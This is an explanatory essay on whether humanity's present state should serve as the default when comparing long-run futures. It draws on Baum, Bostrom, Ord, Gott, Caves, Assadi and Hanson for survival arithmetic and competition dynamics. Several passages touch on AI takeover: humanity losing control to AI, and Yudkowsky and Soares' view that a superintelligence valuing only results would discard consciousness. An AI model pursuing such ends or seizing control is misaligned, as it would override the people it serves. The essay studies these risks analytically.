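# Should the status quo be the default when we evaluate humanity's long-run futures?

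## What does it mean to treat the status quo as the default?

Philosophers, economists and writers on the long-term future sometimes compare what the world might be like in a thousand or a million years and ask which of those futures would be better. These comparisons need a starting point, and most people use the world as it is now. They ask whether another future would improve on the present, and they tend to assume that the present will continue if nobody changes anything. Critics reply that the present state of the world will last only if something makes it last, so its continuation is one possible future among several.

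Life a thousand years from now could be much like life today, with states, markets, families, a population of some billions, and people whose bodies and worries we would recognize. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) calls this a status quo trajectory. The other main paths it describes for civilization are catastrophe, radical technological transformation and expansion into space.

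In another future, states, firms and other groups compete, the more effective practices win, and the result is one that nobody aimed for and almost no one at the start would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future. His historical precedent is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. The hunter-gatherers gradually moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since Assadi defines it only by how it comes about.

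In the remaining future, people choose to change themselves, perhaps by lengthening their lives or redesigning their minds. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, thinks that reaching humanity's full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today."

Someone comparing the three futures is likely to ask whether the competitive and redesigned ones are worth the change, but not to question the one that resembles today. Some writers would defend that asymmetry. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, for instance, lists "making sure that humanity remains human" among the obvious long-term goals. But "status quo" and "default" each have several meanings, which need to be separated before anyone can judge the asymmetry.

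### The state, the trend, and the trend in the trend

Baum and colleagues point out that "status quo" can refer to the state of civilization, the trend in that state, or the trend in the trend (mathematically, a quantity and its first and second time derivatives). Their example is world population, which is rising, but at a falling rate. A forecaster who expects population to "carry on as now" might mean that the number of people will stay the same, that it will keep rising by the same amount each year, or that the yearly rise will keep shrinking.

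These forecasts diverge quickly. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 8 billion people are alive, that the total grows by 70 million a year, and that this increase shrinks by 1 million each year. Let N(t) be the population in millions after t years.

- If the state continues, N(t) = 8,000.
- If the trend continues, N(t) = 8,000 + 70t.
- If the trend in the trend continues, N(t) = 8,000 + 70t − ½t².

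If the population stays constant, it will still be 8 billion after a century. If it keeps growing by the same number of people each year, it will be 15 billion, and if that yearly growth steadily shrinks, it will be 10 billion. After about 215 years, the second population reaches 23 billion and the third reaches zero. Each projection is a reasonable interpretation of "things go on as they are", yet over a long enough period one leads to a stable world, one to a crowded world and one to an empty world. The formulas are too crude for a demographer to use for forecasts this long, but they show how much the result depends on what we assume will stay the same.

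Continuing a present trend can therefore destroy the present state. Economic growth is a more dramatic example. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times larger after a century and about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. Growth of a few percent a year feels normal because it has gone on for generations, but Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that it is very unusual in the whole of history and cannot continue for much longer. He calculates that another 8,200 years of it would require several economies the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he reports that some readers found this so absurd that growth would obviously have to slow long before then. Others thought it possible, since creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material. Their disagreement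 hardly affects the meaning of "status quo", because the present trend and the present state cannot both last that long. If growth slows, the trend has ended, and if creativity sustains it for eight millennia, life at the end would look like nothing anyone now knows.

Less exotic forecasts have the same ambiguity. Baum and colleagues note that some predictions of environmental catastrophe come from extending current trends in resource depletion, and some predictions of transformative artificial intelligence from extending the trend in computer hardware. Both groups of forecasters could say they are only assuming that things continue.

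Most of the dispute about long-run futures concerns the state of civilization, so "status quo" without further qualification means the present state of human civilization in its main features. Baum and colleagues count a trajectory as status quo if important attributes of civilization stay in a form that current observers would broadly recognize, with no radical change in the state or its underlying trends. For example, they would count any world population within the United Nations' 2017 projections for 2100, which range from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and they consider it a matter of interpretation whether today's civilization continues the status quo of a thousand years ago, or even of thirty years ago.

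We also cannot identify the main features from facts alone, because the choice depends partly on what has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake and not for what it brings about. (Baum and colleagues call this "intrinsic value".) A forest might have final value, or it might matter only because people need timber and clean air. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and anyone who thinks that animal welfare has final value will count factory farming as a central feature of the present, perhaps one bad enough to make the present worse than nothing overall. Someone who doesn't count animal welfare may see the end of factory farming as a change in diet that leaves the main features of civilization intact.

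### Four kinds of default

A default is an option with special standing in a comparison. That standing comes in at least four kinds, and an option can have one without the others.

The *inaction default* is what happens if nobody acts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe the status quo alternative as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. Their data included faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs, where doing nothing has the same result as keeping the previous decision, since a professor who ignores the enrolment form keeps the old plan. But the old plan continues because administrators and insurers go on running it. When nobody maintains a thing, doing nothing may not preserve it, as with a lawn that the homeowner neglects.

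The *baseline* is the reference point from which someone counts gains and losses. It need not be the present state. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve v(t), the value that humanity realizes at each moment t, and takes the total value of the future to be the area under the curve. If an action changes the curve from v(t) to w(t), and the future has the same length T either way, the action is worth

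∫₀ᵀ [w(t) − v(t)] dt,

which is the area between the two curves. His baseline is thus a whole path through time. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* has the same structure. There a solid line shows the "default trajectory" of quality of life, a dashed line shows what would happen if all progress came a year earlier, and the shading between them marks improvements and worsenings. "Default" in that diagram covers both what happens without the intervention and the line from which the gains and losses run.

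Whether a policy counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. Suppose humanity now produces 100 units of value a year, and without interference that figure would rise steadily to 200 over the next century. A policy slows the rise, so the figure climbs steadily to only 150. The century then yields 12,500 units, which is 2,500 more than the 10,000 it would have yielded if value had stayed at today's level, but 2,500 less than the 15,000 it would have yielded without the policy.

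Some writers set the baseline much higher still, at the best humanity could achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and Assadi uses this definition when he asks whether an evolutionary future would be a catastrophe. The essay *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* explains that if spreading through the galaxy could create a trillion times more happy lives than exist today, then staying in the solar system reduces the value of the future by a factor of a trillion. By this standard, a future much like the present would be an almost total loss, even though it would be no worse than today.

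Changing the baseline does not by itself change which future is best, because it subtracts the same amount from the value of every option. The baseline affects decisions when people give losses more weight than equal gains, or when they think that taking something away is worse than failing to provide it. Many people think this way, which is why it matters that the present so easily becomes the baseline. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics gives some reasons for this: people have usually considered the current situation first, they know it better and encounter it more often, and its alternatives are hypothetical and so less vivid.

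The *presumption* is the position that does not bear the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to establish guilt, and the defendant can stay silent and still go free. Treating the status quo as the presumption means that people who want to redesign humanity have to make a case for it, while people who want to leave humanity alone do not. The presumption can be weak or strong. One person might give up the status quo once an alternative is more likely than not to be better, while another might want to be 95% sure.

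The *tie-breaker* is the option that wins when the alternatives come out equal. In many legislatures a motion fails on a tied vote, so existing law stays in force. A status quo that is only a tie-breaker has very little protection, because it loses to any alternative that is even slightly better. A strong presumption could save it even from an alternative that is probably better.

A medical example shows how the four differ. A patient has an infection that will get worse without treatment, so getting worse is the inaction default. Her doctor may measure a drug's benefit against either of two baselines, her health today or the decline she would otherwise suffer. But no doctor would give the decline the benefit of the doubt or favor it in a tie.

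### The persistence argument

Using these meanings, we can state the case against the status quo precisely. We will call it the *persistence argument*.

1. A default is what obtains without intervention. ("Default" here means the inaction default.)
2. Over long periods, the present state of civilization obtains only if something maintains it. (This is a claim of fact, and it uses no notion of default.)
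3. The status quo is not an agent and cannot maintain itself. (This too uses no notion of default.)
4. So the status quo is not the default. (The meaning is again the inaction default.)

In premise 3, an *agent* is something that has aims and acts on them. People are agents, and governments and firms plausibly are too. The status quo is an arrangement of agents and their tools, customs and institutions, and an arrangement has no aims of its own. Humanity as a whole probably could not act on behalf of the status quo either. A New Statesman (2023) article on artificial intelligence denies that there is any "species-wide agent" to guide new technologies, and says there are only shifting multitudes of people with conflicting values and purposes.

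"Intervention" in premise 1 could mean any human action, or only deliberate attempts to steer civilization as a whole. On the first reading the argument is true but trivial, because civilization would be gone within weeks if everyone stopped doing anything. On the second, more interesting reading, people go on working, trading, voting and raising children, and the conclusion follows only if maintenance counts as intervention. If ordinary habits and institutions were enough to hold the present state in place, with no one intending the result, then something would be maintaining the status quo, as premise 2 requires, but the status quo would still be what we get without intervention.

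No published text seems to state the argument in this form; it combines claims from several authors writing about slightly different topics. Most of premise 2 comes from Baum and colleagues, who think status quo trajectories are unlikely to persist into the distant future, though they allow that they may underestimate how durable civilization is. Assadi describes the evolutionary future that could follow if nobody guides events. He names three conditions that might prevent it (a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack), but he doesn't assume that any of them will hold.

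The third contributor is the economist Robin Hanson, whose position Carlsmith reconstructs in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Hanson argues that human values have changed dramatically over history, mostly through competition, accident and economic, social and technological change, and little through rational reflection. He expects this to continue and intensify, so that even without AI, people some generations from now would have values very different from today's. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overstates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by the modern world. But he takes the central point seriously and calls this drifting future the "default" one, so for both writers the inaction default is already a process of change.

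Carlsmith also gives an example that shows how little the inaction default settles about value. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. A bystander could divert it towards another button, which will create Bill, who cares about moral duty. The bystander knows that Sally will be created if he does nothing, but he still has to decide whether to divert the boulder.

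People who want to preserve the present can also accept that it will not last without effort. Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* urges readers to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and it opens with the words "To preserve our human future, we must choose". On this view, people have to act to secure a human future. Its defenders are asking for something like a presumption in favor of the present. They might support it with value conservatism, the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat better could replace it. Their critics might attribute the preference entirely to status quo bias, a liking for the current option without a good reason. Neither side needs to believe that the present will continue if nobody acts.

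## How long could the present state of humanity last?

The persistence argument depends on a forecast of how long the present state of civilization would last if nobody looked after it. If it would probably still exist in a million years, then premise 2 is false and the status quo is the inaction default.

Baum and colleagues ask what civilization will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. They describe four classes of trajectory: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. These can overlap, since a technological breakthrough might cause a catastrophe or make it possible to reach other planets. They define "human civilization" as any civilization that traces back to the people alive now, even one run by robots, so the status quo can end while human civilization continues.

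They expect civilization either to die out or to transform, for reasons that apply over very different timescales. The Sun is growing warmer and larger, and will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. This is about as certain as forecasts get, but it doesn't affect the next 10,000 years. They doubt today's civilization could last another billion years, given how frequent major extinction events have been in Earth's history. Farming and industry each changed human life profoundly, which suggests that something else could too. They also think some major transformation is likely "relatively soon" because technology and society are now changing so fast.

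Estimates over thousands of years have to rely on the last two reasons, which are hard to quantify. Farming and industry make two transformations in about 10,000 years, or roughly a 2% chance per century. At that rate, there is a 13% chance of going another 10,000 years without a third. But our species is about 200,000 years old, and two transformations over that whole period is only 0.1% per century, which raises the chance to 90%. Two events are weak evidence for either rate, but the 2% rate seems closer to the truth because both transformations happened in the most recent twentieth of the species' history.

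Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they might be wrong, because past upheavals may no longer be a guide, civilization may be good at avoiding or surviving catastrophes, and radical technology and space travel may prove elusive. They think the opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, since people living in a civilization that dominates the planet will tend to see it as robust. This is a good reason to distrust the sense that civilization is robust, but only weak evidence that it is fragile.

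### Extinction, collapse, plateau, posthumanity

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, divides the possibilities differently. Humanity might go extinct. Civilization might repeatedly collapse and recover. Development might plateau near today's level or somewhat above it. Or humanity might reach what he calls a posthuman condition, a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life, whether or not anyone's biology changes.

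A lasting status quo is one kind of plateau, and Bostrom finds it implausible because humanity would have to have reached its final condition just now, during a period of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. He asks people who doubt that anyone will ever control ageing or build intelligent machines whether they doubt that these technologies are possible or only that they will come soon. If they doubt only the timing, he asks whether 200 years would be enough, or 10,000.

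A plateau somewhat above the present level would avoid the coincidence of development stopping right now, but something would still have to stop it. Physical law might prevent further progress, although Bostrom sees no sign of this. The technology might also be too difficult to develop. But if the work can be divided into feasible steps, difficulty only causes delay, and a real barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence all at once. Or people might choose to stop. They would then have to enforce that choice on every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the means of enforcement, such as global surveillance or control over people's minds, might transform human life anyway.

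This rests on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture: if research never effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. A civilization able to remake its members might therefore leave them as they are, but each generation would have to make that choice again.

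Bostrom then argues that the longer the period, "the less likely it is that technological civilization will remain within the zone" of the human condition throughout. The word "throughout" makes part of this claim true by logic, because nothing can be more likely to last 10,000 years than to last the first thousand of them. The same is true even of a mountain, so the important question is how fast the chance falls, and Bostrom gives no figures for that. He gives plateaus "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse, since a very stable political system might keep everything as it is, a possibility that an endless cycle of collapse and recovery rules out.

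Bostrom also suggests that civilization could become much safer after a few dangerous centuries, because superintelligent machines might guide it or it might have self-sustaining colonies in space. Either development would end humanity's present state, so this added safety is no reason to expect that state to last longer.

### The arithmetic of lasting

Suppose that in each century there is a 1% chance that civilization leaves its present state. This is a round number for illustration, and it falls between the two rates above. The chance that civilization has never left that state after n centuries is

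S(n) = 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that the present state lasts ten thousand years, or 100 centuries, is S(100), about 37%. The chance that it lasts a million years is S(10,000), about 2 in 10⁴⁴, which is roughly the chance that a fair coin comes up heads 145 times in a row. Even if the chance of leaving the present state were only 0.1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years would be 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the chance of leaving would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per century.

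Those figures assume that we know the rate, and we don't. Suppose instead that someone has 10% credence (degree of belief) that the chance of leaving is zero, and 90% credence that it is 1% per century. Then

S(n) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ,

which never falls below 10%, however large n becomes. The forecaster who was certain of 1% put the chance of lasting a million years at 2 in 10⁴⁴. This one is only slightly less sure and puts it at one in ten.

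Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out a more general version. He supposes that the rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum K. Averaging over all those rates gives the chance of lasting for a time t:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), which falls far more slowly than the chance at any single known rate. If K is 2% per century, the average rate is 1%, as before, but the chance of lasting a million years is now 0.5%. This is because each century that passes without a change makes the high rates less credible, so the forecaster expects a longer future even though the civilization has become no sturdier. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive atom of unknown half-life, where only the observer's estimate of the half-life changes.

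The effect occurs only if the forecaster thinks the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if the forecaster is sure the rate exceeds some minimum, the slow decline eventually gives way to the fast one. The table compares four sets of beliefs about the rate, each with an average close to 1%.

| Belief about the chance of leaving per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
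|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 10% credence in zero, 90% in 1% | 91% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| Anything from 0 to 2%, all equally likely | 91% | 43% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Anything from 0.1% to 1.9%, all equally likely | 91% | 42% | 2% | 1 in 4 million |

The choice of row makes little difference over the first 10,000 years. After a million years, the estimate depends almost entirely on how much credence one gives to rates at or near zero, and there is very little evidence about that. The Sun rules out a rate that stays at zero forever, but over a million years a rate of one in a million per century would give nearly the same result. Someone who takes Bostrom's frozen political order seriously could reasonably give such a low rate a credence of a few percent, which would be enough to outweigh the rest of the calculation.

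The rate might also fall over time. Bostrom notes that a pattern of recurrent collapse will end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of it shrinks to zero quickly enough. "Quickly enough" means that the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite number. If the chance of leaving the pattern is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the total is 2%, and there is a 98% chance that civilization never leaves. If the chance is 1% this century, half of 1% the next, a third of 1% the one after, and so on, the total grows without limit and civilization is certain to leave eventually. Even then, there is about a 91% chance that it has not left after a million years.

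All of these figures are probabilities that humanity will never have left its present state. Baum and colleagues include catastrophes after which the survivors rebuild farming and then industry. Someone who counts the rebuilt civilization as a return to the present state would give a higher probability, though no such return is possible after extinction.

### Predicting the future from age alone

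We can make the forecast without guessing at a rate. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. He reasoned that his visit came at no special time, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed, so its future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end its future would be a third as long as its past. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

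For 95% confidence, the same reasoning uses the middle 95% of a thing's life. At the start of that period, a fortieth of the life has passed and the future is 39 times as long as the past. By the end, the future is only 1/39 as long as the past. More generally, something of age a has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting at least t more years. Gott published this rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that our position in the universe is unlikely to be special. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott estimated with 95% confidence that the species would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

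That estimate seems reasonable. Gott points out that it agrees with the fossil record, in which *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the average mammal species 2 million. But to apply the rule we need to know the age of the status quo, and it could have several ages depending on when we say it began.

| What has to last | Age in years | Time left, with 95% confidence | Chance of another 10,000 years | Chance of another million years |
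|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 95% | 17% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 256 to 390,000 years | 50% | 1% |
| Industrial society | 250 | 6 to 9,750 years | 2.4% | 0.025% |

Gott has evidence that the rule works. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, he applied it to the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the limits he had predicted. In a later paper, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on that same day, assuming none serves past the age of 100.

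The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, thinks the rule proves much less than this. He imagines a stranger who knocks on a door and learns that a woman inside is celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her between 1.28 and 1,950 more years, an interval so wide that she will almost certainly die within it and the prediction will count as a success. The rule's mistake shows only in the large chances it gives to very long lives, including an even chance that she lives past 100 and a one-in-three chance that she lives past 150.

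Caves locates the error in the step from not knowing a thing's age to knowing it. If we come across something in progress and have no idea when it began, every division of its life into past and future is equally likely, and Gott's fractions hold. Once we learn its age, we should go back to what we already believed about how long such things last and rule out only the lifespans that are now too short. Let Q(x) be the chance, judged beforehand, that the thing lasts at least x years. Then the chance that something of age a lasts a further t years is

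Q(a + t) / Q(a).

This equals Gott's a/(a + t) only if Q(x) is proportional to 1/x, which Caves shows is the right assumption when we can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. People have an obvious time scale, and so do magazines, whose editors and readers change with the generations. Under Gott's rule, the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, had an even chance of lasting another 123 years. Caves gets 13% with a constant death rate based on a 60-year time scale, and about 31% if the death rate falls as the journal ages.

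Gott's record with plays and world leaders doesn't answer Caves's objection. Gott chose each group by a date, regardless of how long the plays had run or the leaders had ruled, and Caves agrees that Gott's method predicts the right fractions for groups chosen that way. He wanted Gott to bet on individual cases. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, picked the six that were over ten, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favor. Gott declined. In a follow-up paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

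Gott sets limits on the rule. A wedding guest can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because she came to see it begin, and an insurer with mortality tables can make better predictions than the rule does. Gott thinks it is most useful for cases like the human race, where we have only one example and no tables. Caves replies that a species' survival depends on its environment, its genetic variety and, in our case, what we do, and that no universal statistical rule can replace studying those things.

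I expect most readers to agree with Caves about the dogs but hesitate about humanity, and Ord's formula helps explain the hesitation.

At long durations Ord's 1/(Kt) turns into Gott's a/(a + t), so Gott's rule is reasonable for someone who began by taking high rates seriously and has watched the thing survive long enough to rule them out. If the possible rates run only from 0 to 2% per century, industrial society has not lasted long enough to rule out the higher ones. Even at 2% it had a 95% chance of lasting its first 250 years, so its survival is little evidence about the rate. Ord's formula then gives it about a 44% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, while Gott's rule gives 2.4%. The forecasts differ only because the forecasters started with different beliefs, as Caves would expect.

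### Which status quo?

Gott's rule gives the species 800 times as long as it gives industrial society because the species is 800 times as old. Caves's criticism makes both sets of limits doubtful, but correcting them would not remove the difference, because the things in the table differ in time scale as well as age. The record of other mammals suggests a time scale of millions of years for the species. Farming may depend on climate. Baum and colleagues note that it arose in the warm and unusually stable period of the last 10,000 years or so, that such warm periods typically last about 15,000 years, and that greenhouse gas emissions may extend this one by 30,000 to 500,000 years. For industrial society, Bostrom puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 20 years, which makes it hard to imagine several thousand more years of anything like the present.

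How long the status quo will last depends on which features we count as part of it. If only human beings have to survive, it could easily last 100,000 years, but it would then include futures under any government and any economy, some of them horrible. If today's economy and institutions have to survive too, a few centuries may be optimistic. A single institution could also outlast the rest. Bostrom observes that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama once argued, even if the human condition does not last.

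How long the status quo is likely to last depends on how many features define it, as well as which ones. Suppose it has ten features, each with an independent 1% chance per century of disappearing for good. Each feature has a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years, but the chance that all ten survive that long is about 1 in 23,000. If we count the status quo as continuing while at least six of the ten remain, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 12%.

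## What changes the present state, and what could hold it in place?

A rate of change per century combines the effects of many causes, some of which people may be able to influence. One is competition, which has already ended a way of life that lasted for most of the species' history. Once farmers wanted their land, foragers could not keep foraging simply because they preferred it. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. The change took thousands of years, and no Stone Age people had a way to reach an agreement with all the others.

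Not all competition leads to an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense. A country that sets up markets or elections because it wants what they produce has chosen that competition. He also counts a compromise as a choice, even if it satisfies nobody completely.

Competition can bring about an evolutionary future by changing what people do. Anyone who refuses a winning practice loses ground to those who adopt it, and if technology stops advancing, nothing new will displace those practices. Competition can also change what people want. Someone who gained the power to stop the process might then see no reason to, because competition had already shaped their values.

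Assadi admits that his examples about the future are speculative. He imagines minds that run on computers and can easily copy and modify themselves. Minds that worked harder, or enjoyed work more, would multiply, and traits that didn't help with the job might disappear, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case, taken from Bostrom, the minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness brought no economic advantage. Something similar could happen in space, where settlers who used their resources for anything except further settlement would gradually lose out to settlers who didn't.

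*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues against the idea that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. Evolution favors whatever leaves the most descendants. People may enjoy music, jokes and games because these tastes helped their ancestors attract mates and allies, and in a different environment beings without them might do better. Evolution could then go on producing complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything we care about.

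Competition seems much weaker than this today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and relaxing the rules would probably make them more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without being the most advantageous. Assadi accepts all this but gives two reasons why competition might not stay weak. People now earn far more than they need to survive, which lets them pursue things that bring no competitive advantage. If growth reaches physical limits and population keeps rising, that surplus will vanish. Technology also changes so fast that no practice stays advantageous long enough to drive out its rivals, and a slowdown would give selection more time. Both reasons apply only once growth or invention slows, so they count more against a status quo lasting 10,000 years than against one lasting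 200.

### What could stop the competition?

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that win out in competition. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* makes the same point about a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could change the "fitness function", which determines which traits leave more descendants, for instance by taxing a trait that would otherwise spread. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too.

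Nothing like this exists yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency can help a country build civilian reactors, or withhold that help, but it can't force a country to do anything. National elites might gradually give such bodies more power. A new ideology might also unite the world. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 predicting which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam. Conquest is another route. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15% to about 95%.

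A world government would also have to last. Even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life, and competition could resume as soon as the government broke up.

States might manage without a world government if they coordinated well enough. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries have also jointly limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But rational parties can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, and Assadi describes two common reasons:

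- **They can't safely share what they know.** The United States might want to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, but the proof could show an enemy what to destroy.
- **They can't bind themselves.** Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The favored country is now stronger and can come back with new demands.

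Technology might help with both. Leaders might use reliable lie detectors to show their resolve, or rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. But the rivals would have to trust the machines, which could be hard, as a 2015 programming contest showed. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection software that seemed to work correctly but gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

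Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. The sea once protected the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean in this way, because farming peoples didn't yet have ships that could reach the islands. Some of the islanders still live by foraging today. Of the three conditions, this one requires the least from people who want to keep their way of life, since they don't have to persuade or govern anyone else. But it protects only the communities that have such a defence. The islanders did nothing to create theirs and couldn't have stopped others from building better ships.

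### A lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula. Let G stand for a world government, C for strong coordination among many actors, and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C).

The right-hand side is the chance that all three conditions fail. The formula gives only a lower limit because a world government could exist and still allow competition to continue, or could lose control later.

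The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. Assadi says it is difficult to see what else could prevent one, but he leaves readers to decide whether they accept this. Competition might be too weak to overcome habit, or it might happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen. Someone who thinks an evolutionary future would be only 80% likely in that case should multiply the result by 0.8.

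Assadi gives no probabilities of his own, so the figures in this table are illustrations.

| Outlook | Chance of a world government | Chance of coordination without one | Chance of defensive advantage if both are missing | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about everything | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Hopeful, but expects failures to go together | 80% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Even chances | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
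| Doubtful | 20% | 30% | 20% | 45% |

Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The hopeful forecaster reaches that confidence by giving each condition only an 80% chance, which makes her more than 99% sure that at least one will hold. But she may be wrong to use the same 80% every time, because the conditions can fail for the same reason. If a world government never forms because technology makes deception easy, the same technology will also make treaties hard to enforce. A forecaster who allows for this gets an upper limit on the chance of an evolutionary future that is more than seven times as high.

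Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI before an evolutionary future can happen. If that chance is 10%, the limit for someone who gives even chances falls from 12.5% to about 11%.

The present state will last only if people can hold off competition and want to use that power to preserve it. If the chance of an evolutionary future is 12.5%, and we ignore extinction, there is an 87.5% chance that someone will be able to choose, and they might choose to change everything. If only one in five would keep the world much as it is now, the present state has a 17.5% chance of surviving by choice.

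### Change when competition is weak

Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that peace and prosperity have made culture less stable, though they might seem to help keep things as they are. He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. For a culture, the steering comes from variety and selection. There must be many cultures, and those that go wrong must fail and give way to others fast enough to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes in the cultures themselves.

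Hanson says that selection among cultures worked well three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, population doubled only about once every thousand years, and war, famine and disease soon eliminated cultures that went wrong. The environment now changes much faster. National cultures absorbed the peasant ones, and a single culture shared by the world's elites has largely absorbed the national ones. Cultures now rarely die out. Firms still compete, so technology and business practices keep improving. But no individual can easily change the norms that everyone around them shares, and those norms now drift with little to correct them.

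Hanson's best example is fertility. He expects that if present trends continue, world population and the economy will peak and then shrink, and innovation will stop. Small religious groups that have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, have been doubling every 20 years, and at that rate they would dominate the world within a few centuries. Fifteen doublings over 300 years would turn a group of 300,000 people into almost 10 billion. This projection assumes that the groups' birth rates stay as high and their children stay in the group for all 300 years, while everything around them changes. Hanson's other examples, which include excessive regulation and excessive spending on education and medicine, depend more on his own view of what is excessive.

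Even if some details of his diagnosis are wrong, it can still be a problem for the status quo. Assadi describes how strong competition changes a civilization and Hanson describes how weak competition does, so a world government might stop the changes Assadi describes but worsen those Hanson describes. Assadi also mentions Hanson's related worry that a government without rivals would decay, as old firms and old software do. Drifting values would change a culture whether or not the change is bad.

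Competition and drift have no aim, so neither will preserve a feature of human life because people value it. The main reason to expect a particular feature of life or minds in the distant future is "that something actively wants it to be there", according to *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligent machines.

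Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the human way of doing something is rarely the most efficient. Neurons are not the fastest possible computers, and some other fluid might carry more oxygen than blood. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling pleasure or pain. A superintelligent machine that valued only results would therefore have no reason to keep consciousness or happiness unless they were the best means to its ends. They call this a guess, and put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well below 50%.

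The claim is more convincing for the very distant future than for the next few centuries. Useless features can survive for a long time when there is no strong pressure to remove them, and useful ones, such as the ability to plan, may survive whether or not anyone values them. The claim also gives no reason to favor the present in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They want the world to be free to change, but they want it to still have people who care about one another and live full lives.

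### Institutions that need people

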